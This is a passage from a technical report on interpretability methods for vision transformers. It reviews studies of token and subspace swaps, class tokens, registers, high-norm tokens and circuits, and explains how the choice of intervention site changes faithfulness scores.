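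Swapping whole vectors ($k = 768$) also transfers the tokens' position information, so a wheel copied from the right of the source to the left of the base may still be marked as being on the right. Swapping only a learned subspace can preserve the base's position information if that information lies along other directions.

The choice of $\pi$ matters when a concept covers several tokens. In an aligned swap, the top-left token of the source's wheel replaces the top-left token of the base's wheel. In a shuffled swap, any token of the source's wheel may replace any token of the base's wheel. An aligned swap can succeed by moving pieces of tyre to the right places, like pasting pixels. A shuffled swap should work only if each token carries information about the whole wheel.

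### Shape and colour in four tokens

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues made images for which these choices are easy. Each image shows two small objects on a white background, and the network has to classify whether they match in both shape and colour. With 16 shapes and 16 colours, there are 256 possible objects. Each object is about 28 pixels wide and lies inside a square of four patches. The researchers varied each object's position within its square and added noise to the colours, which prevents the network from comparing single pixels. They fine-tuned the network on 6,400 images, half of them with matching objects.

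In a harder task, the image contains two pairs of objects. The answer is "same" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, so the network has to judge each pair before it answers.

For the simpler task, the concept-level causal model has a shape $S$ and a colour $C$ for each object:

$$Y = \mathbb{1}[S_1 = S_2] \wedge \mathbb{1}[C_1 = C_2].$$

Suppose the base shows a red star and a blue star, so the answer is "different". The source contains a blue object and is also labelled "different". If the swap transfers only the colour blue to the red star, the base's objects match and the answer should become "same". In other pairs, the base and source are both labelled "same" and the swap should produce "different". Copying the source's answer would give the wrong result in both cases. This makes the test stricter than the student project on blickets and daxes, where the predicted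 label was also the source image's correct label.

A swap with no effect gets an IIA of 0 on these informative pairs, but a swap that only damages an object's tokens gets 50% if half the pairs start from "same". The damaged object no longer matches the other one, so the network answers "different", which is correct for every pair that starts from "same".

The researchers used a version of DAS that learns which rotated directions to swap and penalises swapping many of them. When one intervention was shared across an object's four tokens, they shuffled the source tokens during training so that the method had to find information about the whole object. They kept the tokens aligned when measuring the scores, so the scores come from an easier condition than the one used in training.

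In a network first trained on images and their captions (a method called CLIP), the swaps worked in the early layers for both shape and colour. From layer 5 on (the sixth of twelve blocks, since the paper numbers them from 0), the swaps did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. On the harder task, scores stayed near 50% in the deeper layers. Lepori and colleagues suggest this may be because transferring the source's overall answer, without any shape or colour, would succeed on about half of those pairs.

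As a control, the researchers took the replacement from the wrong object in the source image. This never flipped answers at a rate above chance, so the learned intervention depends on what the chosen object looks like and doesn't simply push the output towards the desired answer. The evidence that shape and colour are separate also depends on the image pairs. For a colour swap, the paper specifies the source object's colour but not whether its shape differs from the base object's. If the shapes matched, replacing the four tokens entirely would also give the predicted answer.

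Lepori and colleagues also tested shape and colour vectors that no image had produced. They inserted the same new vector into the shape or colour subspace of both objects, which should make them match, or two different vectors, which should make them differ. Sums of two observed states worked best, averages worked less well, and random vectors didn't work at all. The interventions worked best in layers 2 and 3. The network can therefore compare objects it hasn't memorised, but only if the vectors resemble the ones it normally produces.

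### A relation between two objects

For the harder task, Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from a pair's tokens whether the two objects match. The probe was nearly perfect from layer 5 to the end of the network, even though matching is a property of the pair rather than of either object alone. They then added the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of a matching pair, or the direction for "same" to the tokens of a pair that didn't match, and checked whether the final answer changed accordingly.

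The intervention reliably changed the answer at layer 5, but its success fell steeply after that. Adding the direction for the relation that the pair already had changed little at any layer. At layer 5, each value of the relation therefore has a single direction, whatever the pair's shapes and colours. In later layers the probe can still decode the relation, but changing it in the object tokens no longer controls the answer. The added vector comes from a probe's weights, not from a source image as in an interchange intervention, so the result shows that the direction can change the answer but not that the network's own states differ by that much.

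Attention patterns fit this account. In the first six layers, object tokens attend mostly to other tokens of the same object, and this attention peaks at layer 3. Attention to the other object in the pair peaks at layer 6 in the simpler task and at layer 5 in the harder one. After layer 6, nearly all attention from object tokens goes to background tokens, which suggests that the computation may have moved there.

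### Differences between pretrained networks

The researchers repeated the tests on networks with other kinds of pretraining. DINO and DINOv2 learn without labels by producing consistent outputs for different views of the same image. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to reconstruct hidden patches. The table gives test accuracies after fine-tuning. It also gives the accuracy of the network fine-tuned on the simpler task when tested on rendered photographs of 3D objects on a tabletop.

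| Pretraining | Images, millions | Two objects | Two pairs | Rendered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | – | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

Shape and colour swaps worked about as well in DINOv2 as in CLIP, and less well in the networks with ImageNet, DINO and MAE pretraining. The "same" and "different" directions also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in those three. The MAE network's object tokens allow less clean swaps than CLIP's even though it answers 98.0% of the two-object images correctly, close to CLIP's 99.3%, so these differences can't be inferred from accuracy alone. An experimenter who gets a poor score for wheels in one transformer should therefore try another transformer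 before drawing conclusions about wheels.

In a further experiment, each shape appeared in training with only two colours. The networks with better swap scores were also more accurate on new combinations and on new shapes and colours. This correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other, because there were only six networks and they differed in many respects. More direct evidence comes from networks trained from scratch with an added objective that forced half of each object token's dimensions to encode shape and the other half colour. On the two-object task, this objective raised test accuracy from 76.5% to 94.6%. On the task with two pairs, it helped only when combined with an objective that shaped the attention patterns. Together, the two objectives raised accuracy from 50.1% to 94.1%.

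The rendered photographs tested only accuracy and attention. All the successful swaps took place on small, flat shapes placed exactly on the patch grid.

### Why later swaps fail

An object token can encode a wheel perfectly and still lose control of the label. Suppose a transformer has twelve blocks. In each one, the class token picks up one twelfth of the evidence for a wheel from the wheel's patch tokens, and the network outputs "street" if the total exceeds one half. Swapping the wheel's tokens after block $\ell$ affects only the remaining blocks, so the share of the evidence it can change is

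$$\frac{12 - \ell}{12}.$$

Swaps after blocks 1 to 5 give the predicted output on every informative pair. After block 6, swaps that add a wheel fail and swaps that remove one succeed, so IIA is 50% if both are equally common. From block 7 on, IIA is 0. IIA drops abruptly even though the evidence is transferred gradually and a probe could read the wheel from its patch tokens in every layer.

If the experimenter swaps the wheel's tokens at the start and holds them at the source's values through block $\ell$, the class token receives the source's evidence in every block, and the swap succeeds for any $\ell$. Reports of the depth at which a token swap works are comparable only if they state whether the swap covered one layer or all layers up to that depth.

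In the experiments by Lepori and colleagues, the information might have moved to the class token or to other patch tokens. The network may also no longer need either colour once it has compared the two. The swaps fail at a layer close to the seventh block, where Wang and Lu found that image regions typically stop controlling the output in ViT-B/16.

### Which tokens belong to an object

Research on object binding asks whether a transformer encodes which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes on pairs of patch tokens from annotated photographs. Their best probe multiplies the two tokens' vectors $x$ and $y$ through learned matrices:

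$$p(\text{same object}) = \sigma\big(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y + b\big).$$

The probe was correct for 90.2% of pairs on DINOv2-Large. Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, because most pairs come from different objects. The probe's best accuracy was 84.2% on a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9% on CLIP and 76.3% on MAE. It was more accurate than a version that could only multiply matching dimensions, so the information is distributed over many units, but it lies in a subspace much smaller than the full vector.

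MAE performs poorly here, as it does in the shape and colour swaps. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between networks to their training objectives, and Lepori and colleagues suspect the amount of training data. The pretrained networks differ in both, so these comparisons can't separate the two explanations.

Swapping whole token vectors also transfers binding information, which indicates which object a patch belongs to. If the experimenter replaces a wheel's tokens, the new tokens may encode that they belong with the source image's car, while the base image's doors and windows encode membership in another object. Swapping only a learned subspace could leave this information unchanged. Li and colleagues report that removing the binding signal worsens performance on later tasks, so a mismatch might affect the output, though nobody seems to have tested this for swaps between images.

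Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the signal depends on the distance $d$ between two patches of the same object. The probability that the probe assigns them to one object follows

$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

For DINOv3-Large on COCO photographs, the measured value fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 beyond 15 patches, with $\lambda \approx 5.5$ patches and a floor $c$ of about 0.43. The part that depends on distance therefore halves about every four patches. In another measurement, the probe was right on 97.5% of same-object pairs for objects of 2 to 4 patches, but on only 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more.

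A wheel three or four patches wide lies well within this range, unlike a large car, which favours small parts as intervention sites. But Singal also found that the probe groups a part with its whole as readily as it groups two patches of the whole. The network doesn't seem to distinguish the wheel from the car, at least in this signal, so information about the wheel may extend into the car's other tokens. The probe is also 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than objects of different classes, which could make separate variables for the left and right cars' wheels harder to swap cleanly. All of this evidence comes from probes, in a new preprint by a single researcher.

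### Parts that straddle patches

The patch grid is fixed regardless of where objects are. If Lepori and colleagues had placed their 28-pixel objects at random, an object would have touched four patches about 10% of the time, six patches 43% and nine patches 47%. An object that touches nine patches fills only about a third of their area, so the swapped tokens would contain mostly background. A 48-pixel wheel placed at random touches the maximum of 16 patches 88% of the time, and the square around it covers 56% of their area.

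Alignment between base and source also becomes approximate. Suppose the source's wheel starts 4 pixels into a patch and the base's starts 12 pixels into one. Shifting by whole patches leaves the wheels misaligned by at least 8 pixels in that direction. The two wheels may also cover different numbers of tokens. One option is to average the swapped coordinates over the source's mask and give every token in the base's mask that average. This avoids matching tokens one to one but discards differences between them, so it is better suited to transferring the presence of a wheel than its outline.

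*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how many tokens to take from a photograph. It describes an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an image supports a label. The method runs a transformer on a photograph and on a blank white image. For each patch, it takes the states of the patch's token and its eight neighbours from the photograph run and inserts them into the blank-image run. It does this at every layer from the first to two thirds of the network's depth, then lets the class token and the nine patch tokens continue through the remaining layers. The patch's score is the resulting probability of the label. In this report's terms, the blank image is the base and the photograph is the source.

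They compared the method with ten others on ImageNet photographs. If a map is good, removing the patches it identifies should quickly lower the label's probability (deletion), and restoring them to a blurred image should quickly raise it (insertion). The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, and how often the map's highest-scoring point lies on the object.

| Network | Insertion minus deletion: new method / best other | Highest point on the object: new method / best other |
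|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 / 22.8 | 73.4% / 53.1% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 / 31.0 | 74.2% / 56.3% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 / 28.5 | 41.4% / 45.3% |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 / 35.8 | 82.8% / 70.3% |

The new method is best in six of the eight comparisons. The percentages in the last column and their reported margins of about 4 points are consistent with a sample of 128 images. With margins that wide, the small loss on DINOv2 could be chance.

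Izadi and colleagues also varied the number of tokens and found that inserting a single token gave worse results than every version that included neighbours. The colour or texture of the blank image made little difference. Stopping at an intermediate layer worked best, because early states contain little evidence about the class and late ones mix in the background. This is consistent with the failure of single-layer swaps from the sixth block on, because although the insertion lasts through block 16 of the 24 in ViT-L/16, the class token attends to the inserted tokens from the start.

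Such a map can suggest which tokens to swap in a test of the wheel concept. It can't replace the test, because it measures support for a label and has no variable for wheels. A token over asphalt may also score highly because attention has moved information about the car into it. And nine tokens from a photograph among blank ones form a state that ordinary images never produce in the network, a limitation that Izadi and colleagues acknowledge.

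### Removing concepts just before the output

A negative result on ViT-B/16 seems to show that local concepts have no clean place in patch tokens at all. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, developed language-anchored decomposition, which breaks a network's state into named concepts. For each class, a language model proposes 25 phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP then estimates how well each phrase matches each position of the image. With these estimates in a matrix $S$, the method learns a direction in the network's state for every phrase, stored in $W$, so that

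$$A \approx S W^{\top}, \qquad W \geq 0,$$

where each row of $A$ is the state at one position. For a new image, it keeps the directions and estimates how strongly each is present at each position. The researchers then rebuild the state from the concepts, or add or remove the most important ones, and let the network finish.

| Network | Label kept after rebuilding | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
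| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, Places | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

All three scores run from 0 to 1. A high deletion score means that removing the concepts greatly damaged the prediction. In the transformer, removing them did almost no damage.

Akash and colleagues explain this partly by the class token, which they left unchanged. They intervened on the patch tokens with one block still to run, after the class token had already gathered information through eleven blocks. In the twelve-block example, such a swap could change only one twelfth of the evidence. In the two ResNets, the label depends entirely on the cells that the researchers changed. The gap between 0.90 and 0.02 therefore reflects, at least in part, how much of the evidence for the label an intervention at each site can change.

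The same problem affects the two high scores. Akash and colleagues take them as a sign that the decomposition reconstructs the transformer's state well. But if the output barely depends on the patch tokens at this point, even a poor reconstruction would usually leave the predicted label unchanged, and inserting concepts would appear to restore a prediction that had not changed.

The concept maps are separate evidence, because they don't depend on the output. In the ResNets, named parts usually appeared in the right place. In ViT-B/16, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" marked the rock and water around a crocodile. Some phrases, such as "cold blooded", have no clear location in a photograph. Ears do, so the diffuse map for "large ears" is a better sign that information about parts has spread by the eleventh block. "Yellow peel" still appeared in the right place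 on a banana. These examples cover only four classes, have no localization score, and come from a layer well past the one where the shape and colour swaps stopped working.

A test comparable to the one on the ResNets would remove a concept from the patch tokens after an early block and again after each later one, so that the class token couldn't pick it up from them in later blocks.

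## Intervening on the class token and other carriers of whole-image information

A swap at the class token can easily score well without providing any evidence about a concept such as "kitchen". The token is still the obvious place to look for such a concept, because it belongs to no image region and ViT-B/16 computes the label from it alone.

### Copying the source's answer

If the experimenter replaces the whole class token after the last block, the base input can no longer affect the label, so the network outputs exactly what it outputs on the source. As with a whole-layer swap, testing the model $Y = K$ can't reveal this problem.

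The model that outputs both kitchen and person, $(K, P)$, does reveal it. If the network classifies both concepts correctly, the swap scores 100% on pairs that differ only in $K$ and 0% on pairs that differ in both.

A subspace swap can pass on both kinds of pair. Suppose the network computes a kitchen score $w_K \cdot h$ and a person score $w_P \cdot h$ from the final, normalised class token $h$, where $w_K$ and $w_P$ have length 1, and it answers "yes" when a score is positive. Swapping along $w_K$ gives

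$$w_K \cdot h' = w_K \cdot h_s, \qquad w_P \cdot h' = w_P \cdot h_b + (w_K \cdot w_P)\; w_K \cdot (h_s - h_b).$$

If the two weight vectors are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the swap is correct on every pair. If instead $w_K \cdot w_P = 0.6$ and every score is either 2 or −2, swapping in a kitchen raises the kitchen score by 4 and the person score by 2.4. For a base image without a person, the person score goes from −2 to 0.4, and the network wrongly detects a person. Turning the swapped direction 20 degrees away from $w_P$ makes the swap correct on every pair, and DAS can find such a direction.

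Success at this site is still weak evidence, because the output weights already separate the two concepts. The test is more informative for a concept that isn't an output. In the model that requires two of cupboards, hob and sink, neither a base with only cupboards nor a source with only a hob is a kitchen, but swapping the hob into the base should produce one. Copying the source's answer would fail here, as it did on the coloured shapes of Lepori and colleagues.

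The experimenter can also intervene in an earlier block, where the class token has gathered only some of its information. In the twelve-block example, replacing the token after block $\ell$ changes $\ell/12$ of the evidence for a wheel. The swap fails on every informative pair through block 5 and succeeds on all of them from block 7 on. A probe could detect the wheel from the class token after the first block, even though a swap there fails.

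### A network that counts

Huang and Chang found a similar gap in a trained transformer in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32, which has 32 × 32 pixel patches, to report how many objects an image shows, from 1 to 10. Each object was a black square filling one patch or a black rectangle filling three, so the number of black patches doesn't determine the count. The dataset had 1,000 images, a quarter of them for testing, and the network reached 100% accuracy on both the training and test images.

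In the basic experiment, one image shows a square A and a rectangle B, and the other shows only A. Huang and Chang made six kinds of swap between them, one layer at a time. The third column gives the count we would expect if each patch token encoded only whether its own patch contains an object.

| State replaced | Objects in base / source | Expected count | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's tokens | A / A and B | 2 | 1 to 2, in early layers only |
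| Empty tokens in B's place | A and B / A | 1 | 2 to 1, in early layers only |
| A's token | A / A and B | 1 | 1 to 2, in middle layers |
| A's token | A and B / A | 2 | 2 to 1, in middle layers |
| Class token | A / A and B | – | 1 to 2, in final layers only |
| Class token | A and B / A | – | 2 to 1, in final layers only |

The swaps of A's token are surprising because A is present in both images, so replacing its token in one with its token from the other should not change the count. In the middle layers, A's token evidently carries information about the rest of the image.

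That information is incomplete, as the cases with more objects show. Here the layers are numbered from 1 to 12.

| Source | Base | Tokens taken from the source | Objects present after the swap | Count reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 2 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 1 | 2 (layers 8–9) |
| Rectangle, 2 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle, 1 square | 2 | 2 |
| Rectangle, 2 squares | 2 squares | Both squares | 2 | 3 (layers 7–10) |
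| Rectangle, 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle | 1 | 2 (layers 7–9) |
| Rectangle, 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle, 1 square | 2 | 3 (layers 7–8) |
| Rectangle, 3 squares | Rectangle | Rectangle, 2 squares | 3 | Never 4 |

The reported count was never more than one above the number of objects present after the swap. The swaps reached the source's total only when the base had one object fewer than the source. An object token may carry only a rough signal that there are more objects elsewhere, or it may carry the total while the unreplaced tokens shift the answer back towards the base's count. These experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations. The result in the second row doesn't require any information about the total, since two objects are present after the swap.

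Huang and Chang also trained probes to read the count from one token at a time. By the middle layers, the probe on the class token was over 90% accurate, though swapping that token didn't yet change the answer. They suggest that attention is still adding information to the class token, as in the twelve-block example. Probes on object tokens passed 90% only in the final layers, where swapping those tokens had no effect. By then, the count was also easy to read from background tokens. Late in the network, many tokens therefore carry the count, but the label depends only on the class token.

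In the middle layers, neither the class token nor the object tokens reliably transferred the total, which supports the idea that a global concept is diffuse. Swapping the class token in late layers did transfer the total, but this is weaker evidence for a compact count variable, because the count is the network's only output and a late swap copies the source's answer. A network that outputs separate counts of squares and rectangles would allow a better test, in which the experimenter swaps one count within the class token and checks that the other stays the same.

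The study covers one trained network and 20 image pairs, and the objects in its images fit the patch grid exactly. It replaces only whole tokens, so a count variable might still exist along some directions of the class token before the final layers.

### High-norm tokens and registers

Patch tokens can also carry whole-image information in networks trained on photographs. Darcet and colleagues found that in some large vision transformers, about 2% of patch tokens have a much higher norm (vector length) than the rest. These tokens tend to appear in uniform background, such as sky. Darcet and colleagues proposed adding *registers*, extra learned tokens that belong to no image region, so that the network can keep whole-image information outside the patch tokens.

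In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments on more networks. One test used a linear classifier to predict an image's ImageNet class from a single token. Swin and PVT have no class token, so the first column gives their results for the average of the patch tokens.

| Network | Class token | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token |
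|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 81.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 75.8% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 81.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2-S | 74.8% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 82.0% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 80.9% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

In DINOv2-G, a high-norm token is better than an ordinary one for predicting the class but far worse for predicting its own position (7.6% correct against 45.5%). Ordinary tokens also carry a lot of information about the whole image, since in every network one randomly chosen patch token is enough to predict the class of at least half the images.

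OpenCLIP-B and the small DeiT3 have high-norm tokens, so a network doesn't have to be large to have them. DINO and the small and base versions of DINOv2 don't have them. Baxevanakis and colleagues label the longest 2% of tokens "high-norm" in every network, so for DINOv2-S the table compares ordinary tokens with slightly longer ordinary tokens. PVT-b2 reverses the pattern. The position of its high-norm tokens can be predicted from the tokens with 100% accuracy, but this would also happen if they always appeared at the same place.

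Experimenters can choose where these high-norm tokens appear. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 to fewer than ten units in the feed-forward layers. They copied each unit's highest activation to a chosen position and set the unit's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm then appeared at the chosen position. This also worked when the position was an extra blank token outside the image, and accuracy on ImageNet was then 71.3%. Removing the high-norm activations altogether lowered accuracy by about 20%.

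High-norm tokens can confound a token swap on photographs. Suppose the mask includes a patch of plain road beside the base image's wheel, and that patch has become a high-norm token. If the source has no such token there, the swap deletes the base's token, and the label may change for reasons unrelated to wheels. If only the source has one, the swap imports a summary of the source image along with the wheel. The experimenter can check the norms in both images and score the affected pairs separately, or first move the high-norm activations into an extra token, as Jiang and colleagues did.

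Registers create a different problem, because the class token can still draw on them after every patch token has been replaced. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, studied four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They let the class token attend only to patch tokens, or only to registers, in the last layer. In the two smaller networks, patch tokens alone gave almost the same pattern of similarities between images as the full network. In the two larger ones they didn't, and a classifier that used only the patch-based output did poorly. For one photograph in the largest network, the patch-based output had a cosine similarity of −0.009 with the full output, so the two were practically unrelated. Replacing all patch tokens in a late layer of such a network could therefore fail for both a wheel and a kitchen.

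In the largest network, the highest-norm register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between different photographs, mostly because of a few very large dimensions. The normalisation step before attention shrinks these dimensions, and Lappe and Giese argue that the remaining ones can carry information specific to the image. Experimenters should therefore include a register in the test even if its state barely seems to change between images.

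The contribution of registers to the output is less clear. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, trained sparse autoencoders on tokens from the eighth layer of DINOv2-Small. Removing the five most active features from the registers made the network's representation 48.2% less similar to the original, compared with only 0.3% for high-norm tokens. The researchers conclude that registers are about 150 times as important as high-norm tokens.

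However, removing the five least active register features did nearly as much damage, 47.1%, so the effect hardly depends on which features are removed. Part of the damage may come from inserting the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, but the comparison doesn't include a run with the reconstruction alone. Varma and colleagues also replaced registers with their average state, which is closer to a swap. Replacing one register had almost no effect, but replacing a second as well caused a sudden drop of about 50%, which they attribute to limited redundancy. According to Baxevanakis and colleagues, DINOv2-Small has no real high-norm tokens, so the small effect reported for such tokens is weak evidence about networks that do have them.

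### Class information in the background

Removing the high norms doesn't make patch tokens local. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch whose token is most similar to the class token at the output lies in the box around the labelled object. It did in 42.7% of images for a ViT and 41.5% for a ViT with registers. It did in 68.4% for a ResNet, where they used the pooled average in place of the class token.

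Shi and colleagues then masked patches of the input photograph. Masking more than half of them, starting with those most similar to the class token, didn't hurt accuracy and in one case raised it by 1.2 points. When they started with the least similar patches, accuracy fell by up to 60 points. The network can classify the image without the background pixels, yet the tokens at those positions end up resembling the class token. The researchers conclude that class information moves from the object into the background.

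They attribute this to attention across the whole image, combined with training on one label per image. When they restricted attention in a smaller ViT to windows of neighbouring patches, the best-matching patch lay on the object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

The result undermines a common control, in which the experimenter swaps a random background region and expects no effect. If information about the wheel has moved there, swapping that region can change the label too. However, similarity at the output doesn't show that the background tokens affect the label.

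Minimal pairs can be used to measure how information spreads between patches. When the base and source images differ only in the wheel, the pixels outside its support mask are identical. The experimenter can keep the base's wheel tokens and replace all the other patch tokens with the source's. Any effect on the label must then come from information that has left the wheel's patches. Repeating this at each block shows when a token can no longer be treated as representing only its image region.

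### What each patch writes into the class token

Instead of replacing a patch token, the experimenter can replace only what the class token takes from it. In each block, attention adds a sum of contributions to the class token. With $A^{h}_{0i}$ for the weight that the class token gives patch $i$ in attention head $h$ (one of the parallel attention operations), the contribution is

$$c_i = \sum_h A^{h}_{0i}\, W^{h}_{OV}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_i),$$

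where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation step and $W^{h}_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output maps.

*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used these contributions to find out what CLIP encodes about regions of a photograph. It projected each contribution into the space CLIP shares with text and compared it with the names of object categories. For a ViT-B/16, averaging the contributions over the patches in an object's box identified the category 43.1% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the final patch tokens. The best-matching patch lay inside the box for 65.7% of objects when using contributions and 19.9% when using the final patch tokens. The information was harder to read in earlier blocks, and contributions four blocks from the end gave the right category only 7.9% of the time.

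The comparison favours the contributions because they are parts of the class token, which CLIP trains to match text. Nothing trains the final patch tokens to match text directly, so their low score may mean only that their information is in a different form. Part of the drop in accuracy occurs when the network adds the attention output to the patch tokens' previous state, which lowers category accuracy from 35.7% to 15.1%.

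Liu and colleagues read the contributions without swapping them, but a swap is easy to define. For the patches in a mask $M$, the attention update to the class token becomes

$$o' = o^{b} + \sum_{i \in M} \big(c^{s}_i - c^{b}_i\big).$$

This leaves the patch tokens unchanged, so the swap can't affect the class token through other patches. Comparing it with an ordinary token swap would separate the wheel's direct effect on the class token from its indirect effects.

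Each contribution includes an attention weight, so replacing the base's contributions with the source's also mixes their weights. If the class token gives the wheel's patches a total weight of 0.25 in the source and 0.10 in the base, the mixed weights add up to 1.15, which real attention can't produce. This replacement shows what the class token would receive if it also attended to the wheel as it does in the source. The experimenter could instead keep the base's weights and replace only the values, but then the wheel's patches would have less than half the weight they have in the source.

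A swap in one block may also be too small to change the label. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) estimates that many earlier layers contribute to the class token's final state, while the final states of patch tokens come mostly from the last layer. Testing a wheel's direct route to the class token may therefore require swapping its contributions in every block.

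*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) starts with a feature of the final class token, uses gradients to find which patch tokens in the previous layer affect it, and edits the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient. The size of that set could indicate how widely a concept is spread across patches. If all 196 patches of a ViT-B/16 contributed equally to the gradient, the set would contain 157 of them.

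Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that class and patch tokens share fewer large dimensions in deeper layers of a DINOv2 network. A direction that DAS learns for "kitchen" in the patch tokens may not mean anything in the class token, which is another reason to treat the class token as a separate site with its own rotation.

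### Circuits of connections

Each block in a transformer adds its output to the same running state through shortcut connections. We can therefore treat each attention head and feed-forward part as a component that sends its output to every later component. A *circuit* is a set of these connections between components that is enough to perform a particular task.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, searched for such circuits by intervening on single connections. Their pairs consist of an ImageNet photograph $x$ and a copy $\tilde{x}$ from which an inpainting model has removed the labelled object. With $r_u$ for the output of component $u$, a later component $v$ receives

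$$\sum_u \big(i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. The search starts with all connections and drops one whenever this has little effect on the score for the correct label. For each class, it uses 128 photographs that the network classifies correctly.

On a ViT-B, each class's circuit kept nearly all of the accuracy on that class with fewer than 10% of the model's connections. The best competing method needed about ten times as many. If all the attention heads in a block share one input, as in the simplified graph, a ViT-B has about 2,000 connections, so these circuits contain fewer than 200. Related classes had similar circuits. For instance, the circuit for one breed of corgi shared many more connections with the circuit for another corgi breed than with the circuit for revolvers.

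Each connection transfers the states of all tokens, so a circuit can be compact even when a concept is spread over the whole image. Connections are therefore a promising place to intervene on scene types. Intervening on them can't separate a wheel on the left from one on the right unless the experimenter restricts the swap to some tokens.

Repeated searches for the same class found circuits with an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of 200 connections with an overlap of 0.6 share 150. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the network. An experimenter who aligned "kitchen" with one such circuit might then get a low IIA, because other connections still carry the base's value. The same problem arises when two channels both detect wheels.

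Their test is also easier than an interchange intervention with two concepts. It measures whether the network still recognises an object when most connections carry the state from the image without that object. The circuit could also transfer other properties of the object, and the score would not show this. Another approach is to build circuits from features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to extract about 6,600 features across all layers, and replaced the network's computations with connections between them. Such features might match concepts more closely than whole attention heads do.

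### Networks without a class token

Swin and PVT compute the label from the average of their final patch tokens, as ResNet-50 does with its cells. Swapping patch tokens in late layers can therefore affect the label, and a wheel's score does not have to fall to zero at the end of the network.

When a network averages its tokens instead of using a class token, swapping the whole average can copy the answer from one image to the other, so the experimenter again needs subspace swaps and image pairs that differ in two concepts. As in a ResNet, swapping a direction in the average has the same effect as swapping it in every token, if the swap comes after the last normalisation step. The experimenter can therefore change a global concept in a single vector here too, even though the network has no token reserved for it.

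Pooling doesn't keep information about an object in that object's tokens. Shi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 that averages its 49 patch tokens, and used the tokens' similarity to this average to locate objects. This method found the object in only 15.3% of the images in one collection. When they trained the network to average only 7 selected tokens for each channel, the share rose to 32.1%, with almost no change in classification accuracy.

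## How the choice of site changes the faithfulness score

Swapping the representation of the same wheel at the class token, at nine patch tokens and along ten learned directions will probably give three different faithfulness scores. Part of the difference reflects where the network represents the wheel. The rest comes from the test, because the sites differ in size, in how freely an alignment can adapt to them and in what other information the swap transfers. Each of these effects needs its own control.

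### Size

A swap can replace from 768 values, for one ViT-B/16 token, to 100,352, for ResNet-50's whole last map. With DAS, the number of values swapped also determines how much there is to learn. The swap depends only on the subspace that the $k$ swapped directions span, and $k(d-k)$ numbers are enough to specify a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space, many fewer than the number of entries in the rotation matrix.

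| What the rotation acts on | Values | Entries in the rotation | Free numbers when $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token of ViT-B/16 | 768 | 0.59 million | 7,580 |
| Each cell of ResNet-50's last map, with one shared rotation | 2,048 per cell | 4.2 million | 20,380 |
| The whole last map as one vector | 100,352 | 10.1 billion | 1,003,420 |

With a thousand training pairs, the search over the whole map has about a thousand free parameters per pair, so it could fit those pairs without finding anything that holds for other images.

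A larger site can also score higher even if the swapped directions are random rather than learned. Suppose the score for "street" is a linear function of a token's 768 values, and the base and source are equally far from the point where the label changes. The label then changes if the swap transfers more than half of the difference in score. Swapping $k$ random directions transfers $k/768$ of the difference on average, which is 1.3% for 10 directions and 91% for 700. On minimal pairs, swapping 700 random directions would nearly always change the label.

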